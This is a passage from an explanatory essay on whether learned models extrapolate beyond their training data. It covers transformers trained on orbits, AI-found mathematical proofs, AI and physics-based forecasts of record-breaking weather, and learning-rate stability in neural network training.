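### Bins and accumulating errors

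Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits to choices in the design of the network. The first was sorting coordinates into 7,000 bins. A transformer starts with a random list of numbers for each bin, so neighbouring bins are initially as unrelated as bins at opposite ends of the solar system, and it has to learn from the data which ones are close together. Liu and colleagues tested the network that Vafa's team had released and found that the best straight-line fit from these lists to the true coordinates had an R² of only about 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Because gravity depends on distance, a network that represents distance inaccurately will struggle to learn the law.

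More data helps, but finer bins need more of it. In experiments on simple waves, Liu and colleagues found

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training positions. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

Feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers removes this problem but makes the build-up of errors worse. To forecast many steps ahead, the network has to use its own predictions as inputs, and small errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the star or flies away. Bins limit this build-up because they restrict every prediction to a fixed set of values, which may be why Vafa and colleagues found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues instead added random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount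 of noise, plain coordinates gave better forecasts than bins at every dataset size.

### Why the window decides between Kepler and Newton

Even with both repairs, whether the network represented the force more accurately than the shape of the orbit depended on its window, the number of past positions it could use. Liu and colleagues simulated single planets around a fixed star, recorded 100 positions for each, and measured how well a linear function of the network's internal activity could predict various quantities. With a window of 100, the R² was about 0.998 for the shape of the ellipse and about 0.9 for the force. With a window of two, it was 0.999 for the force and only about 0.9 for the ellipse.

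The reason lies in the form of Newton's equations. If r(t) is the planet's position and Δt the time between observations, then for short intervals

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt², with a(t) = −GM r(t)/|r(t)|³.

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the star, whose mass is M. A network given two positions can easily compute the straight line, but it still has to learn the bend, which is proportional to the force.

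A network given 100 positions can instead estimate the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse from many points at once, so errors in single points largely cancel. The two-position rule magnifies such errors. If each position is off by an independent amount of typical size ε, the straight-line part is off by about √5 ε, or 2.2ε. Estimating the ellipse therefore works better for a network that only has to predict familiar orbits. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that longer windows gave more accurate forecasts.

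That advantage may not extend to unfamiliar systems. *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026) reports that longer windows lowered the error on familiar kinds of motion, but that the error on unfamiliar kinds stopped falling early.

### A sudden push and a heavier star

Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned the mechanism will work in situations far outside its training data, but they did not test this. We can work out what ideal versions of their two networks would do in such situations.

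If a collision suddenly changes a planet's speed, the two-position rule gets at most two predictions wrong, because after that both of its inputs lie on the new orbit. A network that fits one ellipse to its whole window will mix the old orbit with the new one until the last old position drops out, up to 100 steps later. It could learn to favour recent positions, but training did not reward this because the data contained no collisions. If the collision throws the planet out of the system, the force rule still applies, but the network's predictions will stay wrong even after the old positions drop out, because the new path is not an ellipse.

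The networks' ranking reverses when the star is heavier. In all of Liu's simulations the product GM was 1, so the two-position network could treat the strength of the pull as a constant. Around a star twice as heavy, a planet on a circular orbit at distance 1 moves √2 times as fast, which is the speed at which it would escape from the original star. When run on its own predictions, the "Newtonian" network would therefore predict that the orbiting planet escapes. It could not correct this error, because two positions give a planet's place and velocity but not the star's mass. To estimate the mass, a network needs at least three positions and training on stars of different masses. A planet's path around the heavier star is still an ellipse, so the long-window network would get the shape right and need to correct only the timing, and its 100 positions contain the information to do that. Vafa's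 network had a long window and was trained on stars of many masses, so it may well be the safest of the three when the star changes, although it has no law of gravity.

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) returned to the 7,000-bin design and fine-tuned several variants on a few force labels per orbit. They then doubled the star's mass without refitting and scored the direction of the predicted forces, with 1 for perfect agreement. The plain network's score fell from 0.34 to 0.27. The best variant, which used positions relative to the star and learned how its internal description of a planet should change over time, fell from 0.54 to 0.41. The force points at the star whatever the star's mass, so a network that had learned this should have kept its score. Because the test scores only direction, it cannot show whether a network predicts that the force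 doubles.

Structure in the equations of motion protected better against error, though not completely. In another experiment by Christou and colleagues, a network received images of a pendulum slowed by friction. When it predicted the images directly, its error in acceleration was about 10 units. When it used a learned energy function to calculate the motion, the error was 0.41. Doubling the bob's mass raised the second error to 1.65, and lengthening the rod raised it to 2.74, because the network had no information about either change.

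### How much theory the experimenters supplied

Liu and colleagues describe the short window as a minimal assumption, and in one respect it is. They built no law of gravity into the network, so it had to learn how the pull weakens with distance. The assumption that the future depends only on the immediate past also applies to many systems besides planets.

But they chose a window of two because they knew that Newton's equation is second order, so position and velocity together determine the motion. If they had chosen the window by forecast accuracy, they would have picked 100 and got ellipses. They also found the force inside the network because they knew to look for it, a limitation they acknowledge. The experiment therefore shows that a transformer can represent Newton's force when someone who knows the answer removes the alternatives. This is useful to an engineer who has a domain theory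 and wants a network to conform to it, but of little help to someone still looking for the theory.

Better data could replace some of this knowledge. If the simulations had included collisions, networks that relied on recent positions would have made fewer errors, and ordinary training would have favoured them, though somebody would still have had to think of including collisions. The training task matters too. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) found that whether a model generalised could depend only on whether training showed the intermediate states, even when the data were identical.

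Christou and colleagues trained their planetary network to also report angular momentum, a measure of rotation that stays constant along an orbit. Over five training runs, this lowered the network's average squared error in position from 0.86 to 0.14. A control that reported a quantity that does not stay constant averaged 2.02, but it still beat the angular-momentum version in two of the five runs. When the researchers supplied masses and velocities as inputs, reporting angular momentum lowered the average error only from 0.23 to 0.14, and it helped in only three of five runs. So part of the benefit seems to have come from extra information in the labels rather than from the conservation law.

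### Proofs found by AI systems

All these networks learned to predict, and people supplied the explanations. Habaraduwa and Elton thought that people would always have to, at least for systems that learn by induction. In mathematics, a result from May 2026 has refuted them. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had believed for decades that the conjecture was true, so the model was not repeating a consensus in its training data.

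In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* reports that only weeks earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had said the problem was still out of AI's reach. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a description of Claude working repeatedly on the problem for months under expert guidance.

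Proofs suit a learned system better than theories of the world do. A theorem states all its conditions, so it will not stop being true next year or in another hospital. A computer can also check each step of its proof. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as 17 million lines in Lean, a language for machine-checkable mathematics, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. No program can certify a theory of influenza this way, because its premises are guesses about a changing world.

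A correct proof also doesn't necessarily explain anything to its readers. The Lean and Mathlib communities wrote that they looked forward to work that would help explain the new ideas in the proof. In *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) puts the written version at about 60,000 pages. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, offers a 265-page guide, written with the help of AI, that still relies on thirteen statements it does not prove. Within five days, people at Anthropic and Claude also rewrote the Lean proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Since the text could be shortened this much and still reach the same conclusion, it was hardly "hard to vary" in Deutsch's sense, although the ideas in it may be.

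### Finding the laws of an invented world

Simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics are a closer test of whether AI systems can produce empirical theories. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) introduced 22 such worlds, including some with invisible particles and some with forces that vary over time. A language model could place test particles, watch how they moved and run further experiments. It then had to submit an explanation in words and a program that predicted the motion. To pass, the model had to keep the program's error below 10% of the variation in the motion and score at least 0.9 out of 1 for its explanation on a rubric written by experts.

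Of the eleven models tested in the spring of 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 26% of the worlds on the first attempt and half within five attempts. This shows that learned systems can produce explanations, since the laws were invented and the models had to design their own experiments. But even the best models kept failing on worlds with hidden structure, such as unseen particles or an extra dimension. Wiemann and colleagues attribute most failures to too little experimentation. One model missed a force that changed over time because it had not taken measurements at enough different times.

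As with the orbits, more accurate prediction did not guarantee better explanation. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 predicted the motion more accurately than Claude Opus 4.7 but passed the test in fewer worlds. Its explanations stopped improving after about four rounds of experiments, while its predictions kept improving. Wiemann and colleagues think the model tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers.

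These models were at least told that there was a law to find. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put language models into worlds with altered physics, where, for example, heavier objects might fall more slowly, and gave them no task and no hint. The models built tools and chose and ran their own experiments. They only partly identified the altered laws, and they never investigated some of the anomalies in their own records.

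## Record-breaking weather: learned models against physical equations

Physicists know the laws that govern the atmosphere, and forecasters have predicted the weather for decades by solving the equations that express them on computers. Unlike the transmission rates in a flu model, these laws do not change when people change their behaviour. Yet neural networks trained on past weather now match or beat the physical forecasts on average with a small fraction of the computing power, and most of them contain no equations of physics. A learned model should be most likely to need a theory when the weather goes beyond anything in its training data.

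### Two ways to make a forecast

Both kinds of forecast start from an analysis, an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere. HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), divides the atmosphere into 137 layers of cells, each about 9 km wide. It uses the equations of motion, heat and moisture to calculate how wind, pressure and temperature in each cell will change over a short time step, and repeats this until the forecast reaches ten days ahead. Many clouds are smaller than a cell, so the model represents their effects with approximate formulas.

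A learned model replaces all of this with one fitted function,

x(t + Δt) = M(x(t), θ),

where x is the state of the atmosphere, θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers and Δt is typically six hours. The program feeds each result back in to get the next one. Engineers usually fit θ to ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the world's weather, using data from 1979 onwards.

Small errors in the analysis grow quickly because the atmosphere is chaotic. ECMWF therefore also runs its physical model 50 times from slightly different starting states. Such a set of forecasts is called an ensemble. If 15 of the 50 forecasts exceed 40 °C, the estimated chance of that happening is 30%.

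The equations of motion are the same at 41 °C as at 39 °C, but a function fitted to past weather is not guaranteed to be accurate above the highest temperature in its data. However, a temperature that breaks the record in one place can be common in another. The United Kingdom first reached 40 °C in July 2022, but other countries had reached it many times during the training period. A network trained on data from those countries may not have to extrapolate far to forecast a British record.

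### Training without the strongest cyclones

Researchers can test extrapolation directly by deleting extreme events from the training data and checking whether the model can still forecast them. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, a learned model from NVIDIA. Strong tropical cyclones (called hurricanes in the Atlantic) have very low pressure at their centres, so the researchers deleted every moment from 1979 to 2015 at which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all storms of Category 3 and above. For comparison, they trained a second version on all the data and a third on data missing a random quarter but still containing every strong storm.

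The researchers tested the versions on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. The two versions trained with strong storms forecast them fairly well. The version trained without them followed the strengthening for about a day, until the pressure approached 988 hPa. Then its forecast storms nearly stopped strengthening, and their pressure barely went below 980 hPa. When the researchers started this version from a storm already below 988 hPa, it forecast that the storm would weaken. All three versions were about equally accurate on ordinary weather and weak cyclones, so the usual tests would not have revealed the problem.

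The researchers also trained versions with strong storms removed from only one ocean. These versions did much better in that ocean, and for many storms their forecasts fell well below 970 hPa, so the network had applied something it learned from storms in other oceans. Storms outside the tropics did not help, although many had equally low pressure and remained in the training data. They draw their energy mainly from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses. To judge whether a new storm is unlike those in a model's training data, one therefore has to know how storms work as well as how low their pressure is.

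FourCastNet is an early model, and newer ones may extrapolate better. But this experiment controls the contents of the training data more closely than any other in this dispute.

### The physical model's lead on records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared HRES with the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. They counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than every ERA5 value for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land, counting each grid cell and time separately.

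The learned models were generally more accurate than HRES over all days, but HRES had smaller errors on the records at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast is), especially in the first few days. The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and the underestimate grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the learned forecasts are implicitly capped near the most extreme value in the training data. They argued that such models essentially interpolate between past weather patterns, while physical principles let HRES extrapolate. In a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke said that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

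### Why a forecast of the average understates extremes

All three learned models give a single forecast instead of an ensemble. GraphCast was trained to minimise squared error, and Pangu-Weather and FuXi to minimise absolute error. Suppose that in some weather situation the next day has a 70% chance of reaching 36 °C and a 30% chance of reaching 42 °C, and that the local record is 40 °C. The mean, 0.70 × 36 + 0.30 × 42 = 37.8 °C, has the smallest average squared error, so a network trained on squared error would forecast it even if it had learned the odds perfectly. It would never forecast a record in this situation, and it would be 4.2 °C too low every time the record was broken. A network trained on absolute error would forecast the median, 36 °C, and be 6 °C too low on those days.

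By comparison, a forecaster who always predicts 42 °C in this situation is exactly right on record days but gives a false alarm seven times out of ten. Anyone who scores only the record days will prefer this forecaster. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

A better method is to forecast the probability of a record each day and score every forecast. The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the record is broken and 0 if it is not. Lower scores are better.

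| Forecast | Error on record days | Average squared error, all days | Average Brier score, all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.8 °C | 4.2 °C too low | 7.56 | 0.30 |
| 42 °C | none | 25.20 | 0.70 |
| 70% chance of 36 °C, 30% chance of 42 °C | 4.2 °C too low, using its mean | 7.56, using its mean | 0.21 |

In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove that if one selects only outcomes above a threshold, even a perfect forecast of the mean will be too low on average, and that raising the threshold never reduces the shortfall. A shortfall that grows with the margin is therefore not proof of a cap.

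Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma, so they also counted false alarms. HRES still did better than a version of GraphCast when they compared the two on cases where both had forecast a record, which avoids selecting cases by outcome.

In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) asked how much information about extremes the single forecasts contain. They converted each model's forecasts into probabilities using what had happened after similar forecasts, requiring that a higher forecast never imply lower temperatures. In the invented example, this would turn "37.8 °C" back into a 30% chance of 42 °C. After conversion, GraphCast outperformed HRES on records of temperature, pressure, wind and rain at every lead time they checked. Because they fitted and scored the conversion on the same year of data, the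 result shows the forecasts' potential rather than what a forecaster would have achieved that year.

Training on squared or absolute error can explain why the learned forecasts were too low on record days, but it does not fully explain why HRES did better. Suppose HRES had the same information in the invented example and produced one of the two futures at random. Its forecasts for the days that reached 42 °C would also average 37.8 °C. To do better on those days, it must contain extra information about which future is coming or forecast extremes too readily. There is some evidence for both. In related work, Biegert and colleagues compared forecasts of records in 2022, starting all models from the same analyses. They found that HRES was still the best at short lead times after the conversion, and that false alarms made up most of its error on extremes, while missed records made up most of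 the learned models' error.

### Learned ensembles on record heat

Newer learned models avoid the averaging problem by producing ensembles. Physics World reported that Zhang's team was extending its tests to these models, but two other groups published results first, in October 2026.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, tested two learned ensembles from Google DeepMind, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's physical ensemble. They used temperatures over land throughout 2022, with forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead. They also included a statistically corrected version of the physical ensemble. If m is the ensemble's mean and s² its variance, the correction replaces them with

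μ = a + bm + a seasonal term and σ² = γ + δs².

The researchers fitted these coefficients separately for each place and lead time to forecasts from 2018 and 2019.

| Ensemble | Heat records above every member | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | Records observed for each one forecast, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 39–45% | – | 1.48 |
| Physical, corrected | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
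| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | about 0.97 |

The first column covers only records that occurred, so an ensemble could do well there by spreading its members very widely. The corrected ensemble benefits somewhat from this because it forecast records too often. The Brier score also counts false alarms, and by that measure both learned ensembles beat even the corrected physical one. WeatherNext 2 had 64 members and the physical ensemble had 50, so WeatherNext 2 was slightly more likely to include an extreme value. But the corrected ensemble had only 51 members and missed about as few records as WeatherNext 2, so the number of members explains little of the difference.

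London broke its local temperature record on 19 July 2022, and the forecasts for that day illustrate the physical ensemble's main weakness. Four and a half days ahead, all the ensembles gave similar forecasts. As the day approached, the physical ensemble's members converged on temperatures that were too low, and 36 hours ahead, every member's forecast was below the actual temperature. The learned ensembles, particularly WeatherGen, still gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred.

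The correction removed most of the excess in missed records and more than half of the gap in the Brier score. Much of the physical ensemble's deficit therefore came from local temperature errors and too narrow a range, which a short formula can reduce. Many forecast centres already apply corrections, often more elaborate ones, so comparisons with the raw physical ensemble exaggerate the learned models' practical advantage. The corrected ensemble is also a modest success for combining theory with statistics. The equations supply the forecast, and a fitted rule adjusts it to each place.

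### Records broken by a wide margin

Van Velthoven and colleagues examined whether the advantage lasts when weather breaks records by larger margins. They compared forecasts from four learned ensembles with those from the physical one, over land in 2022 and two to ten days ahead. The learned ensembles were WeatherNext 2 again, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a reduced version of the model behind WeatherGen. They divided the margin of each heat record by the usual year-to-year variation in the hottest reading for that place and month, and did the same for cold and wind.

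Their main score extends the Brier score from one threshold to every value beyond it:

∫ᵤ^∞ (F(z) − 1{x ≤ z})² dz.

Here F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than z, x is the observed value, u is the threshold, and 1{x ≤ z} is 1 if x is at most z and 0 otherwise. In the invented example, F is 0.7 between 40 °C and 42 °C. The penalty is 2 × 0.7² = 0.98 if the day reaches 42 °C and 2 × 0.3² = 0.18 if it only reaches 36 °C. The score therefore depends on whether the record is broken and by how much, and it also penalizes false alarms.

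Two days ahead, the four learned ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than the physical ensemble when the threshold was the old heat record, and 55% to 62% better when it was two units beyond the record. Their advantage shrank at longer lead times, to between 2% and 10% at the record itself ten days ahead. For cold, the learned ensembles also kept an advantage in nearly every case. For wind, ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead at every threshold, but U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 fell behind the physical ensemble at a lead time of ten days when the threshold was far beyond the record, and GenCast-mini was worse than the physical ensemble throughout.

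The learned models' growing advantage for heat does not show that they can extrapolate to unprecedented heat, because most of it comes from days on which no such record occurred. At two units beyond the old record, the physical ensemble predicted over eight times as many heat events as occurred, and the learned ensembles scored better mainly because they gave fewer false alarms. Avoiding false alarms is a useful skill, because people stop heeding warnings that are usually wrong. Only 28 such events occurred, counting each grid cell and time separately, and some of them probably belonged to the same heatwave. On those 28, three of the four learned ensembles had larger penalties than the physical one.

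The evidence for cold records is better, with 203 events at the same margin. All four learned ensembles had smaller penalties on these events than the physical ensemble, and WeatherNext 2's average penalty was about half the physical ensemble's. No physical law had been added to these networks, so this counts against the claim that a learned model must fail whenever a local record is broken.

### Two versions of the truth

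Not every grid cell has a thermometer, so researchers have to compare forecasts either with ERA5 or with the analyses from which HRES starts. The HRES analyses come from a newer version of the physical model than ERA5 and have a finer grid, about 9 km instead of 31 km. The two datasets often differ on extremes. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES analyses, but only 317,268 were in both.

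The choice of reference dataset can reverse the ranking. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared GraphCast's and HRES's two-day-ahead forecasts of the same 2020 heat records. Measured against ERA5, the typical error was 1.42 °C for GraphCast and 2.27 °C for HRES. Against the HRES analyses, it was 1.40 °C for GraphCast and 0.87 °C for HRES. In their main test, Zhang and colleagues compared each model with its own dataset, which may explain part of HRES's lead. HRES also did best when they compared all models with the HRES analyses, but those analyses may favour HRES. Its advantage is more secure for wind records that occurred, because Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it had the smaller error there with either dataset.

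The learned ensembles' advantage on heat also depends on which dataset the forecasts are scored against. Wessel and colleagues used the HRES analyses for their main results, and Google DeepMind had adjusted both learned ensembles to those analyses in a last stage of training. When scored against ERA5, neither learned ensemble was consistently better than the physical one on records. An earlier version of the model behind WeatherGen, trained only on ERA5, clearly beat the physical ensemble when scored against ERA5 but did worst of all against the HRES analyses.

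Weather stations offer a more independent check, although both datasets also use their readings. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat was 10% better than the physical ensemble's 72 hours ahead and 19% better 84 hours ahead. But about half of the station records were hotter than every member of the learned ensembles had forecast, compared with 62–63% for the physical ensemble. A grid cell's temperature is an average over a wide area, so it can be lower than the reading at a single station.

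The main ensemble comparisons in both October studies cover only 2022, and Wessel and colleagues tested only temperature. Together, the studies show that learned ensembles can forecast ordinary record heat a few days ahead at least as well as ECMWF's physical ensemble, but they provide little evidence about records broken by the largest margins.

### The physics in the training data

The learned models in this contest also rely on physical theory. To produce ERA5, ECMWF simulated the weather of past decades with one fixed version of its physical model, repeatedly adjusting the simulation to fit observations. Where there were no observations, such as high above an ocean, the model's equations filled the gaps with winds and temperatures consistent with measurements elsewhere. A network trained on ERA5 therefore learns partly from the output of a physical model, much as the planetary networks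 learned from simulated orbits. Its forecasts usually start from an analysis that was also produced with a physical model. Some newer systems forecast directly from observations, but these tests did not include them.

A network does not necessarily learn all the physics in its data. Away from the ground, the wind around a tropical cyclone approximately satisfies

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV,

where Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure, r is the distance from the centre, V is the wind speed around the storm, g is the acceleration due to gravity and f reflects the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push of the pressure, and the right side is the outward effect of the air's circular motion and the Earth's rotation. Sun and colleagues found that storms in ERA5 obeyed this balance, but FourCastNet's forecast storms did not within about 200 km of the centre.

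The network failed on unseen cyclones more because it lacked training examples than because it broke the balance. The version trained on all the data broke the balance about as badly, yet it forecast strong storms much better. Forcing the network to obey this law might therefore not have helped.

### Hurricanes in newer models

Newer models seem to have learned more of a storm's structure. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested learned ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones from 2021 to 2023 and 2025. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the paths of the 2025 storms better than the physical ensemble in about 90% of the 41 cases they could score. It also located the strongest winds and the lowest pressure more accurately. Its advantage was larger around cyclones than worldwide, the opposite of what one would expect if learned models worked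 only in ordinary weather.

However, FGN's peak winds were too weak, while the physical ensemble's were closer to the HRES analyses. The training data may be partly responsible. ERA5 understates the strongest winds in cyclones, and FGN's winds stayed close to ERA5's even after its developers adjusted it to the HRES analyses. A learned model trained on data produced with a physical model can pick up the physical model's errors as well as its physics.

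In real cyclones, stronger winds accompany lower pressure, and FGN reproduced this relationship well. When the researchers ranked the forecasts by wind and by pressure, the correlation between the ranks was −0.83, compared with −0.88 in the HRES analyses. FGN's training scored each quantity separately at each location, so it did not directly reward getting the combination right. Reproducing the relationship is less demanding than satisfying the balance equation, because wind can rise as pressure falls even if their values are wrong. Chalumeau and colleagues therefore do not claim that the network has learned the mechanism.

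These results do not contradict the experiment with the missing storms. Large-scale winds mostly determine a cyclone's path, and such winds are common in the training data. FGN had also trained on strong cyclones from every ocean. The researchers tested only storms that had occurred, so their scores do not measure how often FGN would forecast a hurricane that never forms.

### Equations with learned parts, and a warmer climate

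If missing examples are the main problem, a physical model can supply them. Zhang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both suggest using physical models to simulate storms and heatwaves more severe than any in the historical record, and adding them to the training data. The theory would then determine which unprecedented events are possible, and the network would learn to forecast them quickly. Sun and colleagues caution that researchers still have to work out how to insert a simulated storm into a realistic global weather pattern without producing unphysical forecasts.

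Another approach is to keep some of the equations in the forecast model. NeuralGCM, a hybrid from Google, solves equations for the large-scale flow of air and uses a neural network for processes such as cloud formation. The flow equations remain valid in unfamiliar weather, which is a good reason to expect better extrapolation, but the neural network may still encounter conditions outside its training data.

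There is little evidence so far on whether the equations help with unseen extremes. Wessel and colleagues tested NeuralGCM on temperatures in 2020 roughly 1.5 km above sea level, because it does not forecast temperature near the ground. NeuralGCM generally beat the physical ensemble except at the shortest lead times, but on record-breaking temperatures the difference was too small to rule out chance. Temperatures at that height are also easier to forecast than those near the ground. Researchers could test the question by training hybrid and purely learned models on data without strong cyclones and comparing them on Category 5 storms.

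Climate change creates conditions over time that no past dataset can fully cover. Sun and colleagues cite work by Rackow and colleagues in which learned models forecast a few days ahead fairly reliably under climate change. This is plausible, because each forecast starts from an analysis that already includes the warmer air and sea, so the network only has to predict how the weather will change over the next few days. The tests on actual records involve much less warming, because the models' training data ended at most a few years before the test year.

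Climate emulators, networks that simulate decades of weather, do not receive a new analysis every day to correct them. One reason to build them is to estimate how often the rarest storms occur, because they need so little computation that they can simulate many more years than a physical model can. But Sun and colleagues warn that simulating more years will not make those estimates reliable if an emulator cannot produce storms stronger than those in its training data.

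## Learning rates: predicting when training becomes unstable

FourCastNet failed on the strongest cyclones because of what its training data left out. A network can also fail for reasons unrelated to its subject. If engineers set the learning rate too high, each training step changes the network too much, and its errors grow instead of shrinking. Engineers usually find a good learning rate by trial and error, which is practical for small networks but not for those with billions of weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A theory of the network can replace some of these trials with a short calculation that predicts when training becomes unstable.

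### The limit on a simple curve

The goal of training is to reduce the loss L, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training examples. The standard method is gradient descent. At each step, it calculates the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and moves that weight downhill by the slope times the learning rate η.

Suppose a network has a single weight w and its loss is L = λw²/2, a parabola with its lowest point at zero. The constant λ is the curvature, which says how quickly the slope changes. The slope is λw, so one step turns w into

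w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w.

Every step therefore multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. The weight approaches zero only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires η < 2/λ.

With λ = 50, the limit is η = 0.04. At a learning rate of 0.03 the factor is −0.5, so w crosses zero at each step but lands half as far away. At 0.05 the factor is −1.5, and after ten steps w is 58 times as far from zero as at the start.

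The formula gives the limit on the learning rate from the curvature alone, without a failed run. An engineer who relied on a few cautious trials could be misled. Rates of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.015 give factors of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, so each higher rate trains faster than the last, and the engineer could wrongly conclude that 0.05 would be faster still.

A real network has many weights, and its loss curves more steeply in some directions than in others. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a bowl whose curvature is 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. The limit on the learning rate is 2/20 = 0.1. Gradient descent reaches the bottom at a learning rate of 0.09, but at 0.11 it diverges in the steep direction while still converging in the shallow one, so training fails. The limit therefore depends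 on the largest curvature in any direction, which researchers call the sharpness.

The limit also depends on the training method. Many engineers add momentum, which makes each step repeat a fraction m of the previous one. For Boris Polyak's version, the oldest, the limit is (2 + 2m)/λ. For Yurii Nesterov's later version, it is (2 + 2m)/((1 + 2m)λ). With λ = 50 and m = 0.9, these limits are 0.076 and 0.027, so a learning rate of 0.05 is safe with Polyak's method, while 0.03 is too high with Nesterov's.

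### Sharpness rises to the limit

In a real network, the curvature changes as the weights move. Cohen and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent on all the examples at once and measured the sharpness during training. Sharpness tended to rise while it was below 2/η, which they called progressive sharpening. In one standard image classifier trained with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. By the formula, the highest safe learning rate therefore fell from about 0.32 to 0.0009. An engineer who measured sharpness only at the start would choose a rate hundreds of times too high for the end of the run.

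Yet networks train successfully at learning rates that should make them diverge. When the sharpness reached 2/η, the weights began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, as the formula predicts. In a small network with η = 0.01, the swings grew enough to make the loss jump about 215 steps after the sharpness reached 200. But the sharpness then stopped rising and hovered at or just above 2/η for the rest of training, while the loss kept falling unevenly. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

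They also cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through training. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped only when it reached the new limit near 300. This shows that the learning rate sets the level at which the sharpness stops rising, and that the sharpness had not simply finished growing before the cut. With momentum, the sharpness levelled off at the different limits given by the momentum formulas.

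A very low learning rate could avoid the edge, but training would take much longer. In one experiment, training took 3,700 steps at a rate that stayed below the limit and 1,000 at a higher one.

The parabola therefore correctly predicts when the swings will start, but wrongly predicts that they will grow forever, because it tacitly assumes that the curvature stays constant.

### How the swings reduce the curvature

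Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why the networks survive. The mechanism is easiest to see in an invented loss shaped like a narrowing valley:

L = −gz + S(z)y²/2.

Here z is the position along the valley, y is the distance from its centre line, g is how steeply the valley floor descends, and S(z) is the curvature of the walls, which increases with z. One step of gradient descent changes the two positions as follows:

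y → (1 − ηS)y and z → z + η(g − S′y²/2),

where S′ is the rate at which the curvature increases along the valley.

While y is small, gradient descent moves down the valley and the sharpness S rises. Once S exceeds 2/η, y flips sign at every step and grows, and the term S′y²/2 becomes important. Because y² does not depend on the sign of y, this term pushes z back towards the wider part of the valley from both walls. When y² exceeds 2g/S′, this push is stronger than the descent and the sharpness falls. After the sharpness drops below 2/η, the swings in y shrink and the cycle starts again.

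On a parabola S′ is zero, so nothing pushes the sharpness back down. Traditional analyses missed this effect because they approximate the loss near each point by a parabola. Damian and colleagues derived the same cycle for general losses by including the next term of the approximation, and noted that the resulting equations are equivalent to a classic model of predators and prey. They assumed that the sharpness would otherwise keep rising and that only one direction has reached the limit, although in real networks several often do.

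### Predicting the whole path of training

With several directions at the limit, the swings affect one another and are often chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoided this difficulty by predicting only the average path. For one unstable direction, their equation is

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)],

where w now stands for all the weights, ∇L is the slope of the loss, ∇S is the slope of the sharpness and σ² is the average squared size of the swings. The first term describes smooth movement downhill, and the second acts as a penalty on curvature. The researchers did not fit σ² to the data. They assumed that the sharpness stays at 2/η, and only one value of σ² makes that happen. In the invented valley it is 2g/S′, the point at which the descent and the push back balance.

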